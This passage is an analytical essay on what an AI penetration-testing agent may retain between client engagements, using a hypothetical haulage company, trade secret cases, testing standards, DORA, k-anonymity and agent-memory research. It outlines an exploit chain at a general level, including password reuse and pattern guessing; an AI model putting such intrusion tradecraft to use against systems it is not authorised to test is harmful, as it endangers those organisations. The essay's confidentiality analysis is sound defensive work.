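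Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, argues that American courts have neglected the distinction between information that employees memorised intentionally and information that simply stayed with them. Drawing on cognitive science, Murphy suggests that people should often escape liability for remembered information because they lack the state of mind that misappropriation requires. A human tester could use that argument if the weekend gap at Marrowby came to mind unbidden two years later, but an agent's operator could not easily do so. Somebody built the software to record every entry in a vector store for later use, so an entry is much more like the card index than an involuntary recollection.

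### The executive who could not compartmentalise

In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a US federal appeals court went further and stopped William Redmond from starting a new job because of what he knew. Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing, its plans for 1995 and the markets where it meant to spend more to compete. He accepted a senior post at Quaker, which made the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. PepsiCo argued that he would inevitably rely on its plans when making decisions for Quaker, though it did not claim that he had taken any documents. The opinion is published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

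The trial judge agreed that Redmond would do so unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". The appeal judges compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the opposing team with the playbook before a big game. They upheld an order that kept Redmond out of the job until the end of May 1995 and permanently barred him from disclosing or using PepsiCo's secrets.

A column by the law firm FisherBroyles (2026) describes an earlier case in which B. F. Goodrich obtained an order against a departing manager named Wohlgemuth without any evidence that he had disclosed its secrets. The *PepsiCo* judges did not think that taking a similar job at a competitor was enough by itself to justify an order. They distinguished two earlier cases in which the employers had shown little more than that skilled staff were leaving with their skills. Redmond's dishonesty with PepsiCo about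 the new job also counted against him, although the judges conceded that there might have been an innocent explanation. Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged PepsiCo Inc. v. Redmond* says that employers have used the doctrine of inevitable disclosure less often than people expected in 1995.

The case is a warning against giving a human tester assignments that are too closely related. Suppose the second haulage company exchanges bookings with Marrowby over a private connection. A tester who remembers how Marrowby's servers log in to that connection could hardly plan an attack on the other end as if she didn't know, so her firm would do better to send somebody else. With an agent, the firm can instead start a session that cannot read anything from Marrowby. Software can keep what it learned at one company out of its work on another, which the trial judge doubted Redmond could do, provided that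 the information sits in a separate store and not in the model's weights.

### Clauses that free "unaided memory"

Some confidentiality agreements include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever confidential information its staff retain in their "unaided memory". Technology companies want these clauses because an engineer who has studied a partner's product can't unlearn it, and they don't want to be sued over everything that engineer designs afterwards. Many versions exclude information that someone memorised on purpose, and state that the clause grants no licence to patents or copyrights. A company that discloses valuable secrets has good reason to refuse the clause altogether, because it can let the recipient use information that the rest of the agreement protects.

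These clauses depend on human forgetfulness. After a product demonstration, an engineer will probably remember the general approach and perhaps a few striking details, but not four hundred lines of settings. Limited memory therefore gives a testing firm roughly the separation it needs, because people keep the lesson and lose most of the particulars.

An agent's long-term memory does not sort information this way, and can return the text of Marrowby's network map exactly as the agent wrote it. "Unaided" ordinarily means without consulting notes or documents, so a database of notes is clearly an aid. A firm that had trained a model on its engagement logs would have a somewhat better argument, because the model generates its answers without retrieving any record. But the firm would have chosen to train on those logs, so an exclusion for deliberate memorising should cover what the model retains.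 A client can avoid the dispute by striking out the clause, or by limiting it to human memory and stating that it covers no database, log or model.

### Rules for testers

The US standards agency NIST published its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) in 2008. The guide makes outside testers responsible for the "handling, transmission, storage, and deletion of all collected data and resulting reports", in line with the client's rules. The plan for each test should cover how testers store data while they work, what they keep afterwards, and the "removal of data from systems upon conclusion of the assessment". The client should disable or delete the administrator accounts it created for the testers. Testers should remove any tools they installed on the client's machines and any files those tools produced.

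The guide also recommends training courses and laboratory practice for testers, as well as hands-on tests in live environments "on a regular basis to maintain and improve their skills". So NIST expects testers to learn from real engagements, and it places no limit on what they may learn.

The guide recommends that testers record every test with its time, tool and commands, preferably with a script that captures every keystroke, partly so that they can answer accusations of having caused damage. It also says the plan may provide for storing data after the test, for example to track whether the client fixes its weaknesses. A firm may therefore have sound reasons to keep a complete log of the Marrowby engagement for some months, but none of them requires the agent to have access to it. The firm can keep the log as evidence where the agent can't read it and still remove its contents from the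 agent's memory.

The guide also notes that a client's lawyers may require confidentiality agreements that prohibit testers from "disclosing" restricted information to unapproved parties. This wording leaves a gap for an agent, which might use Marrowby's passwords to guess its way into another company without ever showing them to anyone outside the testing firm. Redmond's agreement with PepsiCo prohibited him from using confidential information as well as disclosing it. A contract for testing by an agent should prohibit both too.

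The EU has more specific rules for finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large banks and other important financial companies must undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the standards for these tests. After an active phase of at least 12 weeks, the testers must carry out "secure deletion of information related to passwords, credentials, and other secret keys" that they compromised. They must also securely tell the client which accounts they compromised, remove backdoors and malware, and shut down the systems used to control them. For all other data from the test, the regulation requires secure "collection, storage, management, and disposal".

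The phrase "information related to passwords" is broader than "passwords" and plausibly covers the pattern behind Marrowby's administrator passwords (item 6), which a rule about credentials alone would miss. The regulation also defines sensitive information to include anything that attackers can "readily" use against the client's systems and that would harm the client in the wrong hands. This definition is close to that of an engagement secret and would include the weekend gap and the network map. But the regulation uses the term in its rules on risk assessment and on what reports must leave out, not in the deletion rule. The weekend gap falls under the looser duty to dispose of "other data", which has no deadline.

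The article that requires deletion also requires experience. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red teaming (the imitation of real attackers) and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the testers must supply five references. Clients may make exceptions only in exceptional circumstances, and only if they address the added risk. European regulators want testers who have broken into many organisations and kept none of their passwords. This is the clearest official support for the claim about human testers.

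However, the regulation enforces the two requirements unequally. Article 7 requires the client to keep documents that prove the team's experience and insurance, but not documents that prove deletion. This omission may be tolerable for a small human team, but it is serious for an agent whose memory may exist in several copies, so standards for autonomous testing platforms have to address it separately.

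The testers have four weeks after the active phase to deliver their report, and within ten weeks they and the client's defenders must replay the attack together. They need a record of the attack route for the replay but seldom need the passwords, which the client should have changed by then. An agent's operator could follow the same schedule, deleting credentials when the attack ends and the rest of the record after the replay.

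### The tester's head and the tester's notebook

The professional rules raise a problem for the claim that an agent's memory does the same job as a tester's, because human testers have more than one kind of memory. Besides what is in their heads, they have notes, logs, screenshots and files from the client, along with a shared collection of tools. NIST advises teams to maintain and regularly update a standard system image (a ready-made copy of an operating system with its testing tools). Teams take this toolkit from client to client, but not the data they collect. Before a test, they should also wipe and rebuild any server they have rented.

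An agent's vector store is more like a tester's notebook or toolkit than her memory, because it holds written text that a person can read, copy and delete. A tester already has to hand over or destroy her notes on Marrowby, whereas she only has to refrain from misusing what she remembers. If the vector store is treated like a notebook, the agent's operator has to delete the engagement secrets, not just promise not to use them.

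A model's weights are more like a tester's memory than her notes, since they have no separate entries to delete. But a tester deserves some tolerance for remembering an engagement because she can't help it. That reason doesn't apply to a firm, which decides whether to train on the engagement. If the firm can't separate the skill in its logs from the secrets, it can leave those logs out of training.

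The analogy with human testers supports distinguishing skill from secrets, but it doesn't support giving the agent every allowance the law makes for human memory, since several of those allowances exist only because a person's memory can't be erased.

### Reasons for a stricter line

Exact recall is the most obvious reason. Over a career, a tester forgets nearly all of the addresses and account names she comes across, and she may forget even a password that caught her attention within a week. An agent can retrieve a string of twenty random characters after five years. Forgetting therefore gives some protection to a firm that doesn't enforce its rules on human testers, but none to a firm that uses an agent.

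An agent's memory can be copied, which makes the consequences worse. A tester who changes jobs takes her knowledge to one new employer, but a firm can install the same memory store in a thousand agents, and anyone who steals the store gets the records of every client in it. If a software vendor hosts the agent for many testing firms, the vendor may hold the records of clients it has never dealt with, whereas the maker of a human tester's laptop does not learn what she knows. Copying also multiplies the benefit of a good lesson, so it is a reason to guard secrets more closely but not to discard tradecraft.

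An agent may also work for competitors at the same time. The rules for human testers mostly cover what happens when an engagement ends, which is reasonable for a team that finishes with one client before starting with the next. But if copies of an agent work for Marrowby and its rival in the same week and share a store, Marrowby's secrets can reach the rival's test long before anyone is due to delete them. The agent therefore needs a separate store for each client from the first day. The European Commission requires a comparable separation among people when one company supplies both the threat intelligence and the testers for a test. The company must keep the two groups of staff apart.

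Finally, an agent has no personal duty of confidentiality. A tester who signs a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and her career if she breaks it. An agent cannot sign one, pay damages or lose its reputation in any way that protects the client, so the duty has to rest on the firm that operates it. No client would accept a human tester who was discreet only most of the time, and the leak rates of AI personal assistants give clients little reason to rely on a model's discretion, though some models may learn to respect confidences fairly well.

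### Reasons for a looser one

The trial judge in *PepsiCo* worried that the only practical way to check whether Redmond was using PepsiCo's secrets would be to take his word for it. An agent's operator, however, can record each entry the agent retrieves and each action it takes next. If the second haulage company or Marrowby suspects that the second test drew on a competitor's secrets, an auditor can check what was in the store and what the agent read. Such records are a reason to allow agents some things that would be imprudent with people. For example, if a firm can show that its agent's store contains only general lessons, it need not keep the agent away from a client's competitors for six months, as the court did with Redmond.

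An operator can also edit an agent's notes more precisely than a person can edit their own memory, deleting the addresses and file names and keeping the procedure. A tester who remembers the procedure that worked on Marrowby's document converter (item 7) will remember something about Marrowby's server too. With a careful operator, an agent can therefore carry over more tradecraft than a person can at the same risk to the client. This applies only to written entries that an auditor can read, and doesn't justify leniency about weights, because neither the client nor the firm can see what remains in them.

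The law tolerates a former employee's memory of confidential facts partly because people can't forget on command. A firm can inspect and edit an agent's memory, so if it can delete an entry and doesn't, it has chosen to keep it. That control therefore supports giving agents more freedom than human testers to retain lessons, but with stricter limits on retaining secrets.

### An agent has no living to earn

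The most important difference is the reason for letting employees keep their skills. The judges in *PepsiCo* wrote that trade secret law should not prevent workers from pursuing their livelihoods when they leave a job. An article on the legal website FindLaw says employers may not use the law to keep staff by threatening to make them nearly unemployable in their field. *Distinguishing Employees' "General Skill or Knowledge" From Protectable Trade Secrets* (Bombard and Santeusanio, 2018) describes the employee's side of the conflict in Massachusetts as an interest in building a career on one's own experience and abilities.

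An agent can't resign, and it has no livelihood to lose if its memory is erased. Its operator has a commercial interest in keeping what it learned, since that makes a better product, but this is a much weaker claim than a person's need to work. If protecting workers' livelihoods were the only reason for the skill exception, a client could fairly demand that an agent forget everything, including the rule of thumb about forgotten test copies.

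A good reply is that the exception also benefits others. The FindLaw article adds that mobile employees help competition by spreading knowledge. In security testing, the benefit to clients is more direct. Marrowby gets a better test if its tester has seen the same mistake at twenty other companies, and that makes its customers safer. This is presumably why the DORA standards require past assignments.

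But the reply justifies less than the livelihood argument does. A worker may keep a skill even if no one else benefits, because she earns her living with it. An agent should keep a lesson only if it helps later clients. Peng and colleagues got mixed results with preloaded material, so the operator would have to show that the lesson helps. The operator could also get some lessons without risk to any client, by running the agent on practice networks or reading published research.

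The reply also leaves clients free to negotiate stricter terms. A contract that forbade a human tester ever to use what she had learned on the job would be oppressive, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it. But requiring the firm to erase everything an agent learned at Marrowby harms no worker, and it may even be sensible for a defence contractor or a hospital that cannot tolerate a mistake in separating technique from secrets. Such a client should expect to pay somewhat more, since the firm loses the value of those lessons.

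If every client insisted on complete erasure, however, all of them would get a less experienced agent. Each client would like the agent to use lessons from other companies' networks but keep none from its own. This is a reason to let firms keep general lessons by default and erase everything only when a client asks.

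## Exploit chains and other items that mix the two

An exploit chain is a series of steps in an intrusion, each of which makes the next possible. Every step has a technique, a precondition (something that must be true for the technique to work) and values that belong to the target, such as an address or a password. The agent's route from Marrowby's test copy to its payroll (item 8) is an exploit chain. It is a mixed item because it has a general gain of 12 points and a specific excess of 43 in the invented figures.

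Testers value chains because a combination of weaknesses can be much more serious than any one of them. *Multi-Step Attack Vectors*, a post by the testing firm Praetorian, describes a web product with one medium-severity weakness and two low-severity ones. One of the low-severity weaknesses was only that the product didn't email users when someone added a new access key to their account. Together, the three let an attacker take over an account without the owner noticing. The main lesson is how the weaknesses combine, which an agent would miss if it remembered them separately.

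### Splitting a chain into template and bindings

A template is the general form of a procedure, with blanks in it, and the bindings are the target's values that fill those blanks. CALDERA, MITRE's software for imitating attackers, stores its actions as templates. According to CALDERA's *Basic Usage*, an action can contain variables, which the software tries to replace with values before it runs the action. Some of those values are facts it extracted from the output of earlier actions. An action can also have requirements, which CALDERA's *Learning the terminology* defines as relationships between facts that must exist before the software can use the action.

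CALDERA's users write the template first, and the bindings come from the target later. *Shell or Nothing*, a 2025 paper, also starts from general material. Its testing agent describes each published exploit by properties such as its programming language and the software it depends on. By contrast, an agent's memory of a real engagement is already full of Marrowby's values, and somebody has to work out which parts to replace with blanks. Software can do some of this, but the firm first has to know what a correct split looks like.

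| Step | Technique (template) | Precondition (template) | Bindings at Marrowby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for a neglected test copy of the public website | The company has left one open to the internet | The copy's address |
| 2 | Use the published flaw in the document converter to run programs on the server | The version is affected, and visitors can upload files | The server's address and file names |
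| 3 | Look for passwords in settings files | The agent can read the server's files | The file's location; the service account's name and password |
| 4 | Try the password on other servers | An administrator has reused it | The scheduling server's name |
| 5 | Use the unpublished flaw in the scheduling software to take full control | The company runs that software, and the agent can log in | The server's name and the account used |
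| 6 | Recover other passwords and look for a pattern | The agent has full control of the server | The passwords and the depot-and-year pattern |
| 7 | Try those passwords on the backup server | One of them is valid there | The backup server's name and the password that worked |
| 8 | Look for sensitive records in the backups | The backups contain them in readable form | The location of the payroll data, and the five rows |

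Some of these entries would have been easy to put in the wrong column. The template needs the converter's version number, which looks like a detail about Marrowby, because the published flaw affects only certain versions. The depot-and-year pattern describes how one company's administrators choose passwords, though it could be mistaken for a general rule.

Deleting the last column removes all names, addresses and passwords from the chain. Suppose the remaining template adds 11 points to the agent's chances against unseen targets and 25 against Marrowby. The general gain has barely changed, and the specific excess has fallen from 43 points to 14, which is still too much to carry over. A reader who knows the template came from Marrowby learns that Marrowby's administrators reuse passwords between servers and that its backups are a way into payroll.

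A reader may be able to tell which target a template came from by the order of its steps alone. For example, Marrowby's head of IT might give a talk about the test and mention only that the testers got in through an old website and reached payroll through the scheduling system. Someone who heard the talk and later read the template would recognise the sequence and learn the details the speaker left out.

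### How many organisations fit the description

Privacy researchers have studied the same problem in data about people. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, postcode, birth date and gender. The last three also appeared in medical records that their owner, believing them anonymous, had shared with researchers and sold to industry. Matching the two datasets could put names to patients. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) proposed a standard for preventing this, which requires each person's record in a release to be indistinguishable from those of at least *k* − 1 other people in it.

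For an agent's memory, *k* can be the number of organisations that fit a description. This slightly adapts Sweeney's definition, which counts people in the released data, because a thief who steals a memory store must also consider organisations outside it.

Marrowby's template fails this test badly. The scheduling software is a product for haulage companies, and Marrowby's country has 5,000 of them. The template implies three further facts about the client, none of which is a secret:

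- It runs this particular scheduling software (step 5). The maker's website lists 250 haulage companies that do.
- Its website lets customers upload documents (step 2). Of the 250, 10 have an upload form that anyone can see.
- It keeps payroll data on its own servers (step 8). Of the 10, only Marrowby advertises for staff to run a payroll system in-house.

So *k* falls from 5,000 to 250, then to 10, then to 1. The firm has to count the organisations that fit all the facts at once, because multiplying the share that fits each fact can give the wrong answer if the facts are correlated. For example, a large company is more likely both to accept uploads and to run its own payroll.

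Making the template vaguer raises *k*. If step 5 mentioned only "business software with a flaw", and 20 of the 5,000 haulage companies accept uploads and run their own payroll, *k* would be 20. But the agent would lose the most useful part of the step. It is better to store the flaw as a separate entry, which fits all 250 users of the software and leaves out uploads and payroll.

Small changes in wording may also help less than they seem to. In figures from 2000 quoted by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, Sweeney estimated that postcode, gender and birth date uniquely identified 87% of Americans, and that 53% were still unique when town replaced postcode.

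Which details identify someone depends on what the attacker already knows, and *Lowering the cost of anonymization* states that there is no universal rule for choosing them. A thief who has the testing firm's client list doesn't need to search 5,000 companies. If the list includes three haulage companies, the word "haulage" alone reduces *k* to 3. The firm should therefore count matching companies among its own clients as well as across the market.

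A snooper who narrows a medical record down to ten people may have no way to find out which of them it describes, but an intruder who narrows a target down to ten companies can try all ten. A *k* of 10 therefore gives little protection to a working route into a network, and nobody has established what number would be enough.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law offers a way to decide how much outside knowledge to assume. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, anyone judging whether a person is identifiable must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that holds the data or by another person (quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman, 2025). Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on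 for subject-access requests* lists the relevant factors, including the cost of identification, the time it takes, and the technology available now and in development.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the test in September 2025, in a dispute that arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns the transfer to third parties of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that such data always remains personal. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the court disagreed and ruled that the people in the data are not identifiable for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify them.

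On this approach, the same template can be anonymous to one reader and not to another. The testing firm can identify Marrowby from its invoices, but a stranger may have to search thousands of company websites. An AI agent might finish overnight a search that would once have taken weeks, so a firm that relies on identification being difficult has to keep checking whether the template is still anonymous.

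The GDPR protects the five employees in the payroll rows, and perhaps the administrator who reused a password. It doesn't protect Marrowby or its network layout, because personal data must relate to a "natural person", a human being. A testing firm can still apply Recital 26's test to companies, and a client can require this by contract. The test determines which outside information to assume, and *k* is then the number of organisations that still fit.

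### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is a documented case of a tool whose preconditions identified its target. Its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It combined reusable parts with a payload (the part that does the damage) that fitted that one plant. Human developers wrote it, so it isn't an example of an agent's memory.

Symantec, the security company that analysed an early version of Stuxnet, found that its payload checked for specific equipment before acting. It looked for labels from modules A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) in each module. Each cascade was supposed to have 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. These numbers matched published descriptions of Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* gives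 the same figure of 164 alongside data from international inspectors. The analysts could therefore identify the plant by matching an unnamed record to a public one, as Sweeney had done with patients.

A later version instead identified its target by its motor-control equipment, which had to come from at least one of two manufacturers. eWeek's *New Stuxnet Details May Shed Light on True Target* reported that one was based in Finland and the other in Tehran. The equipment also had to run at very high speeds, which Symantec said only a limited number of applications use. Each of these facts could come from a product catalogue, but very few sites would fit all of them.

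Much of the rest was reusable. Falliere's *Uncovering Duqu* (2012) reports that Duqu, a spying tool that researchers found later, used the same code as Stuxnet with a different payload. Kaspersky's *Duqu and Stuxnet Not the Only Malicious Programs* argues that both came from a single platform dating from around the end of 2007. In Kaspersky's account, the developers prepared for a new attack by changing a few settings in a component that loads the main program. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports an analysis of an earlier sabotage tool, from 2005, that also separated a stable outer program from payloads for particular tasks.

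*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a detailed study of the worm, concludes that the attack was "highly specific" but its tactics and technology were generic. By the definitions used here, the plant's configuration would be an engagement secret and the loading component would be tradecraft. But the worm carried both to roughly 100,000 computers, so anyone who obtained a copy could study the target's configuration too. A testing firm that splits its records should therefore keep the bindings out of any store it copies to other agents. Splitting does not make the generic part safe if attackers obtain it, and Langner expected other attackers to copy the worm's tactics and technology.

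### An unknown flaw in a commercial product

The unpublished flaw in Marrowby's scheduling software (item 9) is just as useful against any other company that runs the software, which is a good argument for keeping it. The next client that runs the software would also rather learn about the flaw from a tester than from a break-in. But until the maker fixes it, anyone who steals the agent's memory could use the flaw against all 250 companies that run the software.

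The security industry handles such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to write and distribute a fix before publishing the technical details. Tanto Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes this practice and notes that the firm finds flaws in widely available software both through its own research and while working for clients. Under NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025), the firm generally publishes 90 days after it contacts the maker or gives up trying. If a fix comes out sooner, the firm publishes 30 days after that. It may publish early, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw.

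Testing firms disagree about who may report a flaw found in a test that a client paid for. IOActive's *Disclosure Policy* treats the flaw as the client's property, typically along with any scripts or demonstration exploits its consultants wrote for the job, and the firm reports on the client's behalf. Praetorian's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves the decision to the client. So does Fluid Attacks' *Disclosure policy*, because a non-disclosure agreement covers what the firm finds for customers. Pentest's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for telling the maker in coordination with the client. Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, by contrast, extends public disclosure to flaws that the firm independently discovers in its customers' technology.

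NCC Group works with the client on a solution, but it may also tell the product's maker about a critical flaw if that would prevent harm to other users and serve the public interest. It gives the maker no information that might reasonably identify the client.

NCC Group's approach is better because Marrowby is one of 250 companies at risk and can't accept that risk for the others. A client still has legitimate reasons to want control over disclosure, since a hurried announcement could draw attackers to its own unrepaired server. The firm should therefore get permission to report in the contract, before the test begins, because a client that refuses afterwards could leave the flaw unreported indefinitely. The firm also has to check that its anonymous report doesn't identify the client. If Marrowby is the only customer that has installed an unusual module, a report on that module identifies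 it.

The agent should not keep the flaw in its memory in the meantime. The firm should move it to a restricted file controlled by named staff and report it to the maker. Once the maker has published a fix, the firm should give the agent the general procedure. If the maker never responds, the firm can do this when it publishes the flaw itself. Staff might decide to warn another client earlier, on terms that Marrowby and the maker have accepted. NCC Group's policy also lets the firm add details of a flaw to its own detection systems, which protects other clients without giving an agent a new way to break in. Governments sometimes withhold flaws from makers altogether to use in their own operations, a practice that needs separate justification.

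### Lessons that belong to somebody else

Suppose Marrowby's own programmers wrote its customer portal, and the agent finds that one customer can open another's invoices by changing a number in a web address. The firm should purge the whole item. Programmers everywhere forget to check permissions, but a capable model's training already covers that mistake, and the only new details (the page and the numbering scheme) apply to one portal. There is also no outside maker to notify, so the report to Marrowby serves as disclosure.

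The verdict changes if a contractor built the portal and sold the same code to other haulage companies. The flaw is then in a commercial product, even if nobody markets it as one, and somebody has to tell the contractor.

The password habit at Marrowby (item 6) is harder to give up because it feels like an insight into human behaviour. Administrators at many companies probably build passwords from local words and dates, and an agent that knows this will make better guesses. But the specific pattern is far more useful against Marrowby, where 12 depots and 15 plausible years give an intruder 180 combinations to try. The firm should purge the pattern and keep the general observation that people base passwords on familiar words, if the agent doesn't already know it. The observation should omit the word "depot", which would point towards a transport company.

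The two-number device can misclassify a supplier's credential. Suppose the company that maintains Marrowby's warehouse doors uses the same password at every customer. Among those customers, the password has a high general gain and no specific excess, so the device would count it as tradecraft. That would clearly be wrong, because the supplier never agreed to a test and its other customers never agreed to let the agent in.

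Langner's account of Stuxnet shows why such a password is valuable to an intruder. He argues that the attackers reached a well-defended plant by infecting its contractors, who had weaker security and permission to connect their equipment. Langner thinks the contractors also carried the worm to their other clients. A password that opens every customer's door system creates a similar path between companies that have no other connection.

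The firm should delete the password from the agent's memory and tell Marrowby, which can ask the supplier to replace it everywhere. Keeping the password would let the agent quickly check whether the next client has the same problem, but the agent can also check by remembering to ask whether suppliers use separate credentials for each customer.

### Reactions, failures and averages

Marrowby's monitoring software raised an alert when the agent added its account, but not for the scan on the first day. This might be how the product behaves with its standard settings, which would help the firm test other clients' defences. It might instead be due to Marrowby's own settings, in which case an intruder could learn from it what the company can't detect. A single engagement isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

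The firm should therefore delete the observation after reporting it to the client. It can then install the product on a practice network, test whether the result recurs, and keep only what it learns there. This doesn't work for the weekend gap (item 5), which is a fact about staffing that a laboratory can't reproduce. Even a list of monitoring products can reveal something about the intended targets. The 2005 tool spread only where it found no trace of certain security products, and the analysts quoted by SecurityWeek inferred that its operators expected to meet those products in the target networks.

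A log of failed attempts can help an intruder even though the methods in it didn't work. It shows where Marrowby's defences are strong, so an intruder can avoid them, and a password that failed on one server may work on another. But the agent can also learn from some failures about a precondition it had missed. If the converter's flaw turns out to be useless wherever an administrator has disabled uploads, for example, that is worth adding to the template. The agent may also have failed because of its own mistake, in which case the lesson is false.

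A failure that reveals no new precondition is weak evidence of how well a method works. If a method has worked at 10 of 20 clients and then fails at Marrowby, its success rate drops from 50% to about 48%. The firm can keep the updated rate and any new precondition, and purge the log.

Statistics over many clients are the safest way to keep experience, but they can still expose a single client. Suppose the agent's memory shows that 14 of 50 clients had a forgotten test copy, and the day after the Marrowby engagement it shows 15 of 51. Anyone who saw both figures would know that Marrowby had one. If the figures were broken down by industry and Marrowby were the only haulage company, the later figures alone would reveal it.

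A further problem with company data is that companies differ in size far more than people do in most respects. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, argue that standard mathematical protections for personal data, including differential privacy, suit business data poorly because extreme records often contribute so much to the results. If 49 clients have 10 exposed servers each and one has 5,000, the average is about 110, which reveals more about the largest client than about the other 49. The median, or middle value, is 10.

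Official statisticians have struggled with this for years. According to *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (2025), researchers still request a public file of individual business records from a 2007 American survey, because producing an updated file that is both private and useful remains an open problem. A testing firm's task is easier because it needs only a few simple rates. It should keep these rates but update them in batches of several clients, use medians where one client could dominate, and avoid breaking the rates down into small groups.

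### Chains with no useful template

One objection is that this splitting preserves very little. Without Marrowby's details, most of the chain amounts to looking for neglected servers, collecting passwords and trying them elsewhere, which a capable model could already do before the engagement. The intrusion worked because one company happened to have a particular combination of weaknesses, and a template can't preserve that combination without describing the company.

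The objection is right about many chains, but a chain that is useless as a whole can still contain useful steps. The firm could keep three parts of Marrowby's chain: the rule of thumb about test copies, the cleaned procedure for the converter and the warning about the scanner. It should store them as separate notes, and nothing the agent can read should show that they came from the same job. Suppose these notes together have a general gain of 8 points and a specific excess of 1. Compared with keeping the whole chain, the firm has given up 4 points of general gain and removed nearly all of the danger to Marrowby.

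This doesn't work when the combination is the lesson, as in Praetorian's example. The agent can keep the lesson in that case, because thousands of web products might have the same three weaknesses. A rarer combination may fit only the company where the agent found it. The firm running the agent could wait to see whether the combination turns up elsewhere, but recognising it would require remembering it from the earlier engagement.

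The firm could instead rebuild the chain on a practice network while the rules of engagement still permit it to use the findings. The network would model an invented company with different software and a different layout from Marrowby's, and the firm would keep only what still works there. If the chain works only when the practice network closely resembles Marrowby's, there is no template to keep. Stuxnet is an extreme case because it checked for numbered modules and 164-centrifuge cascades, and a version general enough to fit other plants could not have picked out Natanz.

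A firm should purge such a chain completely, however ingenious it is. Later clients usually lose nothing, because a chain that works at only one company has no general gain. They lose something only where a few very similar organisations share the same rare weakness. If three hospitals have the same unusual arrangement of equipment, what the agent learned at one would help it greatly at the other two, but the template would have a *k* of only 3. With the first hospital's permission, the firm can warn the other two directly, and they can fix the problem without waiting for an agent that remembers the chain to test them.

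## Keeping a lesson without the target's details

A careful person could split Marrowby's exploit chain into template and bindings in an afternoon, but a firm whose agent works for hundreds of clients a year needs the agent to do most of the splitting. Researchers have built agents that write general instructions from their own past runs, though mainly for everyday tasks on websites, such as shopping and looking up addresses.

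### From one run to a general lesson

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that later papers still use for comparison. After the agent completes a task, a language model reads the log and extracts "workflows", routines likely to be useful again. An order for dry cat food, for example, contains a routine for finding a product in an online shop. The model replaces specific values with named blanks, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each workflow has a description of its purpose and a series of steps, and each step records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and its action. The agent receives the stored workflows along with its next task.

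An agent with workflows completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which span five websites. A comparable agent without workflows completed 15.0%, and a version of it that could also read each page's code completed 23.5%. All three ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Removing the particular values didn't seem to hurt the agent's performance. A variant that kept full sequences of actions with their original values scored 35.6% on WebArena, almost exactly the same as the version with blanks. On Mind2Web, another collection of web tasks, the version with blanks got 45.1% of individual steps right and the variant got 43.4%. Wang and colleagues think that full examples bias the agent towards page elements that resemble the ones in the example. The two versions also divided the logs into routines differently, so the blanks may not explain all of the improvement.

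These blanks were meant to make workflows more useful, not to protect anybody. One of the paper's examples of a good workflow is "search for a product on Amazon", which still names the site. In a testing firm's memory, the equivalent would be "get into Marrowby's booking site".

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores advice instead of routines. After each run, a language model writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The model is instructed to write lessons that apply across tasks and are not tied to particular websites or queries. It writes about failures as well as successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, including the failures raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. When the researchers added failures to Agent Workflow Memory, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

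A language model also decides whether each run succeeded, and on the shopping tasks it was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, varying this accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference to the results. Mistakes may matter more for an offensive agent than for a web agent, because a bad tip could lead it to crash a client's server rather than waste a few clicks.

Work from 2026 mostly refines these two designs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises Agent Workflow Memory for having no way to learn from failures, recoveries or inefficient runs. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on consolidating agents' memories offline, the workflow store stays compact because it grows with the variety of routines rather than the number of runs, whereas ReasoningBank's store grows quickly. The size of the store matters to a testing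 firm because its staff can review fifty entries but not fifty thousand. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that future agents should rewrite their own instructions from long-term logs. This would make it much harder for a firm to tell which client's details had shaped a given instruction.

An offensive agent can use the same basic method with more safeguards. Take the warning that the scanner misreports the document converter's version (item 11):

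1. **Pick the episode.** The agent selects the part of the first day's log in which the scanner and the second check disagreed, and ignores the rest of the engagement.
2. **Replace values with named blanks.** The server's name and address become "{server}". The names of the scanner and the converter stay, because the lesson is about them.
3. **State the preconditions.** The warning applies only when this scanner examines an affected version of this converter.
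4. **Check for leftovers.** Software searches the draft for every name, address and password that the agent recorded at Marrowby. A separate model, which has seen only the draft, then tries to work out which client it came from.
5. **Review.** A member of staff reproduces the scanner's mistake on a practice server and approves or rejects the draft.
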